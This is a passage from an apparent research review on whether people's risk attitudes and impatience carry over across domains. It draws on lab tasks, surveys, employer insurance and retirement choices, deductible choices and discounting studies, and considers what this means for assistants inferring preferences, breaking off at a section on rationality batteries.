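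The tasks agreed better in the surveys than in the laboratory, perhaps because the survey tasks were more alike. Bagaïni and colleagues sorted their survey measures into 14 domains, but the tasks covered only gambling, insurance, investment and work, and most were about money. Frey and colleagues' laboratory tasks included balloons, cards and traffic as well as lotteries. Similarity mattered throughout the surveys. The researchers could explain 27.6% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, and 18.7 percentage points of that came from whether the two measures shared a domain and whether they were of the same type.

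### How much of the disagreement is noise

For tasks, correcting for noise raises Bagaïni and colleagues' average correlation to 0.80. The same calculation for Frey and colleagues, using the retest correlation in place of reliability, gives only 0.08 / 0.46 = 0.17.

If the true figure is 0.80, different tasks measure nearly the same thing but measure it badly, so a system could give someone many tasks and average the results. With a correlation of 0.20 between tasks, the average of n tasks measures what they share with a reliability of 0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)), which reaches 0.8 at 16 tasks. What they share would account for 80% of the stable differences between people on a new task of the same sort. If the true figure is 0.17, each task mostly measures something the others don't. It would take 46 tasks to measure the shared part with the same reliability, and that part would account for only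 17% of the stable differences on a new task.

The 0.80 may be misleading because it comes from dividing one average by another. Suppose two tasks each have a reliability of 0.40 and correlate at 0.36, while two others each have a reliability of 0.10 and correlate at 0.04. The corrected correlations are 0.90 and 0.40, which average 0.65. Dividing the average correlation (0.20) by the average reliability (0.25) gives 0.80 instead.

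Timing is probably a bigger problem. Bagaïni and colleagues correlated measures from the same round of a survey, but estimated reliability from how consistent scores were between rounds. Suppose someone is in a reckless mood on the day of the survey and takes more risk in every task. The mood raises the correlation between tasks, and because it has passed by the next round, it also lowers the reliability estimate. The correction divides the correlation by the reliability estimate, so both errors make the corrected correlation too high.

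The size of this effect is uncertain, but it could be large. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) gave 1,950 Americans two similar lottery valuations within one survey. They estimated that noise made up only 25% of the variation, which implies a reliability of 0.75. At that reliability, correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.20 between tasks only to 0.27. This comparison is rough because the tasks were not the same, but it agrees with Frey and colleagues' finding that combining lotteries did little to make them more stable. A better test for transfer would correlate one task today with a different task months later, since a passing mood could not inflate the result.

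Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of measures explained almost none of the variation in how well they agreed. Pairs of more reliable measures should agree better if noise is the main thing keeping correlations low, so this is good evidence against that explanation for risk measures in general. Reports of smoking, for instance, have a reliability of 0.91, but that does not make them a good guide to how someone invests. The evidence about tasks is much weaker, because only 262 of the 5,149 correlations that remained after the researchers pooled similar ones were between two tasks. The reliability of tasks also varied little, from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment, so differences in reliability could not have explained much.

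Frey and colleagues applied the noise correction to each pair of measures separately. The gap between tasks and the other measures remained, but some of the tasks' correlations rose so much that the researchers chose not to build a model on them. They cite advice to correct only measures with a reliability of at least 0.7. The evidence suggests that the lasting agreement between tasks is well below 0.80, though nobody has measured it precisely. Even 0.80 would support transfer only from one kind of money task to another, because the surveys contained no tasks about health or driving.

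### What self-descriptions measure

People's descriptions of their own attitude to risk are more stable than their test results and agree better with each other, so a system might do better to ask people than to test them. Whether this would work depends on why the answers agree.

The favourable explanation is that people know their own risk preferences. *How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) argues that people infer these preferences from their experiences. The answer to a general question can therefore reflect years of behaviour, while a task records a few minutes. Frey and colleagues point to similar evidence on impulsiveness. Self-reported impulsiveness correlates at about 0.5 with reports from people who know the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Self-reported self-control also predicts drug use and financial security better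 than tasks do.

The less favourable explanation is that the questionnaires agree because they all rely on self-description. Someone who sees themselves as daring, or who tends to pick the ends of a scale, will score high on many of them. Frey and colleagues gave all the questionnaires in one block at the end of the day, which might also have inflated the agreement. They reply that the tasks were also given together and did not agree, and that the order could not explain the high retest correlations. This answers the worry about order well, but a lasting self-image can produce high correlations over six months as easily as a trait can. The risky activities that R predicts were also self-reported.

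In the surveys, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.06 with the activities they reported, so measures can disagree even when both rely on self-report. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that this is partly because activities depend on opportunity (people without cars cannot drive dangerously). Some people may also drink or smoke as much as they do because of addiction rather than a taste for risk.

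Unlike a general question, DOSPERT separates risk-taking by domain, but its scores were still only weakly related to choices in behavioral tasks. In *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, the total score correlated at 0.69 with a questionnaire on sensation seeking, but at only 0.08 with a balloon task and 0.09 with a choice between gambles. The financial part of DOSPERT correlated at 0.18 with the choice between gambles, which is twice the total score's correlation but still far below 0.69. A high score also need not reflect a bias. Frey and colleagues note that people may see different risks and benefits in different domains, so a woman who says she would go rafting may love rivers, or may not know that people drown in them.

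Chapman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that self-descriptions do not measure what tasks measure. They analysed eight datasets with about 13,000 participants. In the survey of 1,950 Americans, people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and also said how much money they would accept in place of a lottery. They answered each kind of question twice, so the researchers could correct for noise. After this correction, the correlation between the self-rating and the lottery answers was 0.13. The self-rating correlated more strongly, at 0.19, with how much money people gave to another participant.

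Men rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation more willing to take risks than women did. This difference did not shrink when the researchers held people's lottery choices constant, so the willingness to take risks that the lottery measures does not explain it. People who rated themselves as risk-takers were more likely to smoke and binge drink, but they also exercised more and ate more fruit and vegetables. Some answers may reflect how people use the scale. Participants with lower cognitive ability were especially likely to answer 0, 5 or 10, though Chapman and colleagues found much the same habit in lists of lottery choices.

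This criticism applies to single questions, and Chapman and colleagues suggest that longer questionnaires about behaviour, such as DOSPERT, might do better. They also treat paid choices as the standard, but someone who finds the reports from friends and family convincing could take the correlation of 0.13 as a reason to distrust lotteries instead. Either way, a system that infers goals from behaviour has to interpret choices, and a correlation that low means self-ratings account for less than 2% of the differences in how people chose.

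## Insurance and pension choices by the same households

People may choose inconsistently between laboratory lotteries because the sums are small and the tasks are unfamiliar. Insurance and pension choices are a fairer test because people make them with their own money. Employers and insurers also record what each person chose and what the alternatives would have cost. Economists have used these records to check whether people who are cautious in one such decision are also cautious in the others.

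### Six decisions at one company

In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) studied 12,752 American employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer. Each employee had chosen coverage for five kinds of insurance through the company and decided how to invest their contributions to a 401(k) retirement account.

Within each kind of insurance, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk they left with the employee. Health plans, for example, had family deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything) ranging from nothing to $3,000. For the 401(k), the researchers measured caution by the share of contributions that went into two nearly risk-free funds. They ranked employees by caution in each of the six decisions and correlated the rankings.

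| Rank correlation | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| 401(k) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The ten correlations between kinds of insurance average 0.27, and the highest are between similar products, such as the two kinds of disability cover. The five correlations between insurance and 401(k) choices average 0.04. People who expect to be ill have reason to buy more of several kinds of insurance, which could explain some of the correlation between those choices. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims, the average correlation across all six decisions fell only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.16 in one version of the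 analysis.

These figures understate how stable people's attitudes are, because people with different attitudes can choose the same option. Suppose dental cover is so cheap that only the boldest employees decline the fullest plan, while drug cover is so expensive that only the most cautious buy it. Each employee could have exactly the same attitude to risk in both decisions, and the correlation between the two choices would still be close to zero.

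Einav and colleagues therefore compared the correlations with a more realistic standard, how well demographics predict the same choices. An employee's other five choices explained 23% of the variation in health insurance choices, compared with 4% for age, sex, race, pay and other personal details. Without drug insurance, the choice most closely related to health insurance, the others still explained 8%. Demographics predicted 401(k) choices better, explaining 4% of the variation compared with 0.4% for insurance choices. The researchers consider the common element within insurance important, and it is clearly real. But demographics predict these choices badly, so predicting better than they do is a weak test for a system that has to interpret one person's decisions.

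The correlation between health insurance and 401(k) choices was somewhat stronger among employees who were older, better paid or more active in managing their investments, but it stayed below 0.12 in every group Einav and colleagues examined. They suggest that such employees may make fewer mistakes, so their choices reflect a common attitude more accurately.

### From a deductible to a level of risk aversion

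Rank correlations do not measure how risk-averse anyone is. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) estimated risk aversion for 702 households that had each chosen three deductibles: one for car collisions, one for "comprehensive" car cover against losses such as theft, and one for their home. They knew the price of every deductible on offer, and used each household's characteristics and past claims to estimate how often it would claim on each policy.

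A simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose a household makes at most one claim a year, with probability μ, and has the utility function −e^(−ry), where y is money and r measures caution. The most it will pay to cut its deductible from D to d is

(1/r) × ln[(1 − μ + μe^(rD)) / (1 − μ + μe^(rd))]

When r is close to zero, this is μ(D − d), the amount the household expects to save. More cautious households will pay more.

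Say the household has a 10% chance of a claim on its car and picks a $500 deductible. It pays $60 more than it would have for a $1,000 deductible, so its r must be at least 0.00027. It turns down a $250 deductible that would have cost another $40, so its r can be at most 0.0014. For its home, where the chance of a claim is 3%, it also pays $60 to cut the deductible from $1,000 to $500, although this saves it only $15 on average. That requires an r of at least 0.0019, so no single r fits both decisions. The car choice implies that the household would pay between $113 and $193 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, while the home choice implies at least $241.

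Barseghyan and colleagues used a slightly different utility function and allowed for several claims a year, but they ran the same kind of overlap test that Holzmeister and Stefan later used on laboratory tasks. All three ranges of r overlapped for only 23% of households, compared with the 14% expected if households had picked their deductibles at random. They rejected the hypothesis that each household has a single level of risk aversion, and the result held under several alternative assumptions. Many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

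### The ranking holds better than the level

Einav and colleagues seem to reach a more favourable conclusion, but they asked how people rank in risk aversion, not how large their risk aversion is. They also ran an overlap test like the one for deductibles, except that they gave each of the six decisions its own multiplier, the same for every employee, which made the losses in that decision count for more or less. They chose the multipliers that made as many employees as possible consistent. With these multipliers, a single personal level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for up to 30% of employees, and all five insurance choices for 38%.

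Some of those employees pass the test too easily. About 5% took the safest option in all six decisions, and 26% took it in all five kinds of insurance. Any sufficiently high level of risk aversion explains such choices, so passing the test is weak evidence that these people have a stable attitude.

Without the multipliers, the share of employees consistent across all six decisions fell to 5.3% in the paper's text, or 8% in its table. Either figure is close to the 5% who always took the safest option. The two studies therefore agree that the level of risk aversion changes between decisions. Their findings on rank are also compatible. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) found that households' deductible choices were rank correlated across the three policies, as the insurance choices were at Alcoa.

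A shift in level would be fairly easy to correct if it were the same for everyone. If every household's r doubled when it insured its home, an assistant could measure the doubling once in a large sample and apply it to each customer. At Alcoa, a multiplier for the 401(k) alone raised the share of consistent employees to 28%, nearly as much as multipliers for all six decisions did. But most employees still failed the test, and correcting for a common shift would not change a rank correlation of 0.04. An assistant could predict almost nothing about how cautiously an employee wanted to invest from how much insurance that employee had bought.

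In *Learning about Stability of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2025) worked out what correlations between choices imply about the attitudes behind them. Their method tests stability more strictly than a correlation does and makes fewer assumptions than a full model of how people choose.

### Similar stakes

The three deductibles put similar amounts of money at risk. *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) added choices of two liability limits, which set the most an insurer will pay if the customer injures someone or damages their property. A deductible usually exposes a household to a loss of hundreds of dollars, whereas a low liability limit can expose it to a ruinous lawsuit.

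Households ranked in roughly the same order of caution across decisions with stakes of similar size, but not across decisions with stakes of very different sizes. This held when the researchers allowed for differences in wealth and access to credit, which affect whether a household can absorb a large loss. An assistant that learned a household's caution from its deductibles would therefore have little basis for choosing its liability cover, even for the same car.

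But similar stakes are not enough. Einav and colleagues estimate that the difference between the riskiest and safest options at Alcoa was mostly worth between $100 and about $1,000 a year. The 401(k) fell within this range. Putting an average year's contributions entirely into risky funds earned about $420 more than putting them into safe ones, with a standard deviation of about $510. Employees may have been thinking about decades of savings instead of one year's contributions, in which case the stakes were less similar than they look.

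The insurance decisions had similar stakes, and employees also made them in the same few weeks on a single worksheet. They made the 401(k) decision separately. Einav and colleagues regard the shared format as an advantage because it removes differences that have nothing to do with risk. But it could also have inflated the correlations, since someone who ticks the fullest cover on every line will look consistently cautious.

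Investing and insuring may be different kinds of decision. Armantier, Foncel and Treich (2023), in *Insurance and portfolio decisions*, found that wealthier households hold more risky assets but also buy more insurance, so they seem more willing to take risks when investing than when insuring. They attribute this partly to people's wish to avoid regret and partly to the risk that an insurer will not pay. Wealth could therefore help to hide a common attitude to risk, although at Alcoa, employees' 401(k) choices remained nearly unrelated to their insurance choices even among those with similar housing wealth.

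### Inertia and options nobody considered

Some apparent instability might come from old decisions that people never revisited. An employee who chose a 401(k) allocation at 25 and health insurance at 45 may have changed in between. Alcoa's employees are useful for testing this because the company introduced new health, drug and dental plans in 2004 and changed the prices of disability cover. New employees had made all six decisions recently, yet their 401(k) allocations were no more closely related to their health insurance than other employees' were. Leaving out the roughly one in ten employees whose insurance choices all matched the defaults also made little difference.

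Inertia can also make people look more stable. When Alcoa left its benefits unchanged from 2004 to 2005, employees' choices correlated at between 0.85 and 0.9 from one year to the next. When it replaced its health plans between 2003 and 2004, health insurance choices correlated at only 0.20. Differences between the old and new plans would have lowered the correlation somewhat, but a system that learned from these employees' renewals would greatly overestimate how settled their attitudes were.

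Households may also not look at every option. The calculation for the car assumed that the household had considered a $1,000 deductible and rejected it. If it never noticed that option, the extra $60 it paid is not evidence of caution. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) drops this assumption and finds that deductible choices are then compatible with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, these households would pay less than half a cent above their expected loss of $100.

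### Misjudged odds and distorted weights

The household that seemed too cautious about its home may have misjudged the odds. If it thought the chance of a claim was 6% rather than 3%, an r of 0.0010 would be enough to explain its choice, and the same r fits its choice for the car. But it would have made the same choice if it knew the chance was 3% and weighted it as if it were 6%. Its choices alone do not show which explanation is right. Telling the household the true odds would correct a mistaken belief but might not change how it weights them.

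Insurance choices can distinguish distorted probability weights from ordinary risk aversion if people have more than two deductibles to choose from. With a 10% chance of a claim and a risk aversion coefficient (r) of 0.0014, a household would pay $121 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, but only $40 to cut it from $500 to $250. The larger cut is worth about three times as much because large losses hurt a risk-averse household disproportionately. A household with an r of zero that only exaggerates the chance of a claim would pay exactly twice as much for the larger cut, because it removes twice as much loss.

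Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2011), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, showed that insurance data can identify distortions of this kind. They also showed that loss aversion distorts choices in the same way as overweighted probabilities, so one cannot tell the two apart without strong assumptions. This is a serious problem for estimating a person's λ from their insurance choices and using it elsewhere. The estimate might instead reflect how the person treats small probabilities, which would matter much less for a coin flip.

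Households look far more stable once the model allows for distorted probabilities. In the 2016 study, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum could not reject stable preferences for about five in six of the households whose choices the model could explain. These households also accounted for the rank correlations between policies. Much of the instability found in 2011 may therefore have come from assuming that households weigh probabilities correctly. The improvement is partly automatic, because a more flexible model is harder to reject. All three decisions also had similar stakes. Still, the result is some of the best evidence that one planner can explain several of a household's decisions.

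To test whether the distortions were only mistaken beliefs, Barseghyan, O'Donoghue and Xu ran an online survey that offered people deductible choices closely modelled on real ones and told them the probability of a claim. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants still overweighted the chance of a loss, so ignorance of the odds cannot be the whole explanation. However, they overweighted it more than real customers did, so the survey found the same kind of distortion as in the market but overstated its size.

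The Alcoa estimates point in the opposite direction. For health, drug and disability insurance, the multipliers that worked best were between 0.42 and 0.55, as if employees expected only about half of the losses that occurred. People often underweight common events, such as routine medical bills, and overweight rare ones, which could explain the difference from the property insurance results. But this doesn't explain short-term disability well, since only 6% of employees claimed in a year. The multipliers are crude and also reflect anything else that affects a whole domain, including how the company presented its plans. But if they do show how people judged their risks, an assistant that corrected health insurance choices for the overweighting found in car insurance would make them worse.

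### When the model of choice is wrong

Choosing the wrong model causes prediction errors even when the person's attitude to risk has not changed. The 2018 review by Barseghyan, Molinari, O'Donoghue and Teitelbaum illustrates this with a household that has a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Suppose the household will pay up to $1,000 for full insurance, twice its expected loss of $500. It could be risk averse, with a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of about 0.00014, or it could be risk neutral and treat the 5% chance as 10%. If a regulator then requires every policy to carry a $2,500 deductible, the risk-averse household will pay up to about $852 for the new policy, while the household that exaggerates the odds will pay up to $750. At a price of $800, only the risk-averse household would buy the policy, so an observer who assumed the wrong explanation would mispredict the choice.

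The right help for the household also depends on which explanation is correct. Full insurance at $900 is a good purchase if the household is risk averse, but if it has got the odds wrong, it is paying $900 for something worth $500 to it. Barseghyan and colleagues recommend asking people how likely they think a loss is. This would help separate mistaken beliefs from attitudes to risk, though it would not settle whether a distorted weight is itself an error.

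People who are more cautious in one domain than in another may not be making a mistake. *Pure Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers people who value two outcomes equally when the outcomes are certain but treat them differently when they are risky. Expected utility theory rules this out, but such a person could be more careful with a home than with a car because they want to live that way.

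## Discounting of money, health, food and effort

Present bias is more clearly an error than caution, because it makes people break their own plans. If it were equally strong in every domain, a system could measure it with small sums of money and allow for it when the same person skips a check-up or puts off a tax return. Researchers have compared people's impatience for money, health, food, drugs and work, but they have used several formulas, some of which don't separate present bias from ordinary impatience.

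### Three formulas for impatience

In exponential discounting, each day of delay shrinks the value of an amount A by the same factor δ, so that after D days its value is

V = δ^D × A

An exponential discounter can be very impatient but never abandons a plan just because its date has arrived. Moving two options a week closer multiplies both values by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

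In hyperbolic discounting, the formula behind the simulated visits to the doughnut shop, the value is

V = A / (1 + kD)

A higher k means steeper discounting. Value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. *Delay Discounting* (Odum, 2011) describes this pattern across many species, populations and types of reward.

Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate outcome keeps its full value, and any later one is worth

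V = β × δ^D × A

Here δ represents ordinary patience and β represents present bias. A β of 1 means no present bias, and lower values mean more.

Suppose a man with a β of 0.75 and a δ of 1 can do 10 pages of paperwork on Saturday or 12 pages on Sunday. On Wednesday both jobs are in the future, so he discounts them to 7.5 and 9 pages and plans to work on Saturday. On Saturday the 10 pages count in full, while Sunday's 12 still count as 9, so he puts the job off and ends up doing two extra pages. With a β of 1, he would have kept to his plan.

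Most psychologists report k, which mixes patience with the tendency to break plans. β comes closer to isolating that tendency. Two people may both value $100 in 30 days at $50 today, even though she discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1/30 and he discounts exponentially with a δ of 0.977. Their valuations differ at other delays (she values $100 in 60 days at $33, and he values it at $25). But a questionnaire that fits k to everyone will give him a high k too, although he never reverses a plan. A correlation between people's k in two domains may therefore mean that their patience carries over, that their tendency to break plans does, or both.

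### Money and health

According to standard economic theory, a person should discount money and health at the same constant rate. In two experiments, Chapman and Elstein (1995), in *Valuing the Future*, found that people discounted them at different rates. Chapman ran three more experiments, using hypothetical choices, for *Temporal Discounting and Utility for Health and Money* (1996). People tended to answer different questions about money consistently, and likewise questions about health, but their rate for money poorly predicted their rate for health. She called this domain independence.

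Discount rates for health and money might differ even if people were equally patient about both. Researchers usually infer the rate from how much more of something a person wants in return for waiting. If a second week of good health matters less to someone than the first, they will ask for many extra healthy days and look impatient. Chapman found that differences in how people valued amounts of health and money did not explain the low correlation between the two rates.

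Still, for both money and health, discount rates were higher for short delays than for long ones, for small amounts than for large ones, and for gains than for losses. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the higher rate for short delays, although the difficulty of evaluating delayed outcomes might also explain it. So the kind of bias may carry over from money to health even though its size for a given person does not, and Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that this alone could be useful.

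It may also be better to group decisions by whether they involve gains or losses than by subject. In *Discounting future green*, Hardisty and Weber (2009) compared money, health and the environment, and concluded from the correlations that discount rates depend more on whether an outcome is a gain or a loss than on which of the three it concerns. A system that had measured someone's impatience for a bonus might therefore predict how they would treat a fine less accurately than we would expect, given that both involve money.

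### Food, drugs and other rewards

Later studies compared money with many other rewards and usually found a stronger relationship. From 38 studies, Odum, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Delay discounting of different outcomes*, collected 86 correlations between how steeply people discount money and how steeply they discount something else. The average correlation was 0.35, and 83 of the 86 were positive. The table groups the correlations by reward and uses the midpoint of each group's confidence interval as its average.

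| Compared with money | Number of correlations | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, heroin, marijuana | 12 | 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Alcohol | 9 | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Food and soft drinks | 22 | 0.41 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Vouchers and gift cards | 5 | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.63 |
| Entertainment, exercise and others | 11 | 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| Health or freedom | 11 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
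| Sex | 16 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| All | 86 | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

Odum and colleagues conclude that discounting is partly a trait, as Odum had argued in 2011 from her laboratory's data. They calculate that it would take more than 16,000 unpublished null results to make the overall correlation indistinguishable from zero, which is strong evidence that the domains are related. But transfer needs much more than a nonzero correlation. The overall correlation is 0.35, so differences in how people discount money account for only about 12% of the differences in how they discount other things.

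Noise explains less of this than it might for risk. Odum and colleagues cite studies in which discounting correlated at 0.91 with a retest a week later and at 0.72 with a retest two years later, far above the correlation of about 0.2 for lottery choices after five years. If both measures have a reliability of 0.72, the standard correction for noise raises the correlation between them from 0.35 to 0.49. Even that could be too high if people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, a problem similar to that of the single insurance worksheet at Alcoa.

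All 86 correlations involve money, so they don't show whether someone's impatience for food predicts their impatience about health. *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards* (2022) includes one pair of non-monetary rewards. Discounting of social media followers correlated at 0.60 with discounting of likes, while the correlations with money were 0.35 for followers and 0.45 for likes. For different amounts of the same reward, the correlations were above 0.70. Correlations were thus higher between similar rewards, as they were between similar insurance products at Alcoa.

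*Distinct delay discounting patterns in anorexia nervosa* (2025) found almost no correlation between discounting of money and discounting of exercise in either patients or the comparison group, even though people were consistent within each task. It also reports an agreement score of 0.76 between the two tasks, which is hard to reconcile with such a weak correlation.

### Why people wait less willingly for pizza

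The level of discounting also changes with the type of reward. In 98% of the comparisons that used k, Odum and colleagues found steeper discounting for the nonmonetary reward than for money. Their average corresponds to a k about three times as large. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in 60 days is worth $62.50 now, but if k is 0.03, it is worth about $36. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (2024) describes the same difference when researchers offered pizza worth as much as the money, so the gap is not just due to the nonmonetary rewards being less valuable.

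Surroundings can also change how steeply people discount. Odum and colleagues revisited a study of 20 people with gambling problems who made choices about money both at a betting facility and in a place such as a coffee shop. The participants discounted more steeply at the betting facility, but their scores in the two places correlated at 0.88. A system could correct for a shift like this if it were the same for everyone, but 20 people making the same kind of choice in two places are weak evidence that this would work across domains.

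Multiplying everyone's k by three for food would be a mistake, however, if the extra impatience is reasonable. People who had never had a drinking problem discounted alcohol more steeply than money, and people without eating disorders did the same with food, so wanting to avoid withdrawal, an early explanation for steep discounting of drugs, does not fully explain the pattern. Odum and colleagues think part of the reason is that people expect to want these things less in future. Students in their laboratory most often named pizza as their favourite food, and people eat less pizza as they get older. A student who would rather have ten pizzas this month than fifteen in ten years may therefore be right to expect to want pizza less by then.

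A study by Stuppy-Sullivan and colleagues, which Odum and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. Participants chose between sums of money, said what they would buy with each sum, and then chose between those purchases, such as dinner with friends today or a tuition payment in 160 days. They discounted the purchases about as steeply as the money. The delays were fairly short, and participants expected to want each purchase on the day they would get it. But each question also stated the purchase's dollar value, so participants may just have compared prices.

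Under both explanations, some of the way people discount food could still be a mistake. But an assistant that treated the whole difference between how people discount food and money as a bias would push them to save up food they will not want.

### Present bias for work and for money

Studies of effort measure β more directly, because people can choose in advance how much work to do and choose again on the day. In *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015), participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, first ahead of time and again when the earlier date arrived. In a companion experiment, they divided money between dates. The average β was 0.89 for effort and 0.99 for money, and only the effort figure differed reliably from 1. People with more present bias about work were more likely to want to bind themselves to their earlier plan, which suggests that they saw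 their reversals as a problem.

Augenblick and colleagues found almost no relationship between a person's β for money and their β for work. But if nearly everyone's true β for money is close to 1, most of the differences between people's estimates are noise, which would not correlate with β for work. The result shows that the money task was useless for predicting who would put off work, but not that present bias in one kind of work fails to predict present bias in another.

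Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found a very different correlation, 0.77, between the βs for effort and money across the 77 people in the analysis. Over three days, participants chose how many typing jobs to do that day or on a later day, at wages between 1p and 9p a job, and everyone received all their pay on the third day. People chose about 14% fewer jobs when the work was for the same day, which gave a β for effort between 0.70 and 0.79. The β for money, between 0.93 and 1.09, did not differ reliably from 1.

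Part of that correlation may come from the design, because both estimates use the same-day choices from the first two days. The estimate for effort compares them with choices about later work. The estimate for money compares them with same-day choices on the third day, when pay was immediate rather than still to come. Someone who happened to feel energetic on the first two days would look less present-biased about effort, because they put off less work, and about money, because they worked hard for delayed pay. If the three sets of choices were equally noisy and nobody differed in present bias, the two estimates would still correlate at about 0.5. The observed 0.77 is higher, so some of the relationship is probably real, but the design could account for more of it if choices on the first two days were noisier than the others.

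An assistant would also need to know whether a person is aware of their own present bias. Cerrone and colleagues had participants predict their later choices, and used these predictions to estimate how much present bias each person expected to have. These expectations correlated at only 0.30 between effort and money. A model that forced both β and people's beliefs about it to be the same in the two domains fitted the data significantly worse. It also suggested that people were almost fully aware of their present bias, with an expected β of 0.74 and an actual β of 0.71. The separate estimates for effort were 0.80 and 0.70.

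The difference in present bias between money and other rewards is well established. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.94 for money and 0.75 for everything else, where a lower β means stronger present bias. Present bias for effort was weaker than for food and other consumable rewards, but stronger than for money.

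This gap is large enough to mislead a system that measures β with money. Suppose a trip to the gym takes 8 units of effort now and brings a woman 10 units of health later. At a β of 0.75, the later benefit feels like 7.5, so she stays at home, although she would be better off going. A system that assumed a β of 0.94 would predict that she goes for any benefit above 8.5. When she stayed at home, it would infer that she values the health benefit at less than 8.5, and it might stop reminding her to exercise.

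### Payments that people can borrow against

People may show so little present bias over money because they can spend it at a different time from when they are paid. Suppose someone can have $100 today or $110 in a month, and can borrow at 2% a month. Even if they badly want to spend $100 tonight, they should choose the $110, borrow $100 now and repay $102 in a month, which leaves them $8 better off. Their choice depends on the interest rate they face and reveals nothing about their β. Small sums don't even require borrowing, since a participant with £20 in their pocket can buy lunch today whether a £1 payment arrives tonight or on Thursday. People cannot store up effort in the same way, so choices about work should reveal present bias if it exists.

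The objection is well supported. It predicts a β near 1 for money and a lower β for effort, and Augenblick and colleagues and Cerrone and colleagues both found this pattern. Odum and colleagues mention a study of Thai participants who discounted rice less steeply than their currency during a period of economic instability. This reverses the usual order, which makes sense if people doubted what the money would buy later.

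However, many people do not treat money choices as the objection says they should. Choosing $1,500 now over $4,000 in five years, an option in one early survey, means turning down a return of about 22% a year. Anyone who can borrow at a lower rate than that should wait. Cheung and colleagues' average β for money is also reliably below 1 (interval 0.905 to 0.972), even after they corrected for selective reporting. If money choices reflected only interest rates, it would be odd for them to correlate at around 0.4 with choices about food.

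People's finances could also explain some of this evidence. Those who are short of cash and cannot get a cheap loan have good reason to take early payments, and may also find it hard to wait for food. Heroin users discount money more steeply than other people, but lenders may also refuse them credit. On balance, choices about dated payments do seem to measure something lasting about a person, but part of what they measure is the person's financial situation, which a system should not carry over to decisions about exercise. Measures of effort or consumption are a better starting point for present bias, though even these may not share a single β. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment in which present bias differed between healthy and unhealthy foods.

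### From questionnaires to flu shots

A discount rate from a questionnaire helps interpret behaviour only if it is related to what people do. Chapman, Brewer and colleagues (2001), in *Value for the Future and Preventive Health Behavior*, tested this with 679 university employees who knew that their employer offered free flu shots. Of these employees, 41% had got one. A flu shot takes some time and causes a sore arm now but may prevent an illness months later, so patient people should be more willing to have one. The employees said whether they would rather pay a $70 fine for a towed car now or a different fine in four months. They also chose between a seven-day flu now and a shorter or longer one in four months.

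Neither answer was more than weakly related to getting the shot. In two further studies, similar questions did no better at predicting whether patients took their medication for high blood pressure or cholesterol. The change of domain can't be the only reason for the weak relationship with flu shots, because one of the questions was about flu. Going from an imagined choice to a real one was enough to remove most of the relationship. A person's discount rate could still be stable, since whether they get a flu shot also depends on how likely they think they are to fall ill and how much they dislike needles. But a system would need to account for these other factors to estimate how much impatience contributed to a missed flu shot.

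Results for addiction are more encouraging. Chapman, Brewer and colleagues describe several studies in which heroin users, smokers and heavy drinkers discounted money more steeply than comparable people. But another study found the opposite for smokers, and in a survey of 508 people, the men who put more value on future money exercised less. These are also differences between groups, which can be clear even when discount rates poorly predict any one member's behavior.

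Asking people about their self-control does not seem to replace measuring their choices. *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* (2026) analysed answers from 8,453 people. Questionnaires on self-control, grit and impulsiveness formed one factor and the discounting measures formed another, and the two were only weakly related. Present bias was also only weakly related to the discounting factor. Its loading, a measure from −1 to 1 of how strongly a score goes with a factor, was −0.25, compared with 0.91 for δ. So even a good general measure of patience would reveal little about how often someone breaks their own plans.

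Discount rates for money correlate more strongly with financial behaviour than with other behaviour. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested choice tasks for impatience and attitudes to risk, and found that people's results were reliable and very stable over time. The results correlated well with the financial decisions people reported making, but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other important areas of life.

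## Do people who fail one reasoning test fail the others

Reasoning problems reveal errors more directly than choices about risk or delay, because many have a right answer that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Psychologists combine such problems into rationality batteries, in which each test targets a different bias or skill. If people who fell for one bias also fell for the others, a system could measure their general susceptibility once and allow for it everywhere.

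### What a battery contains

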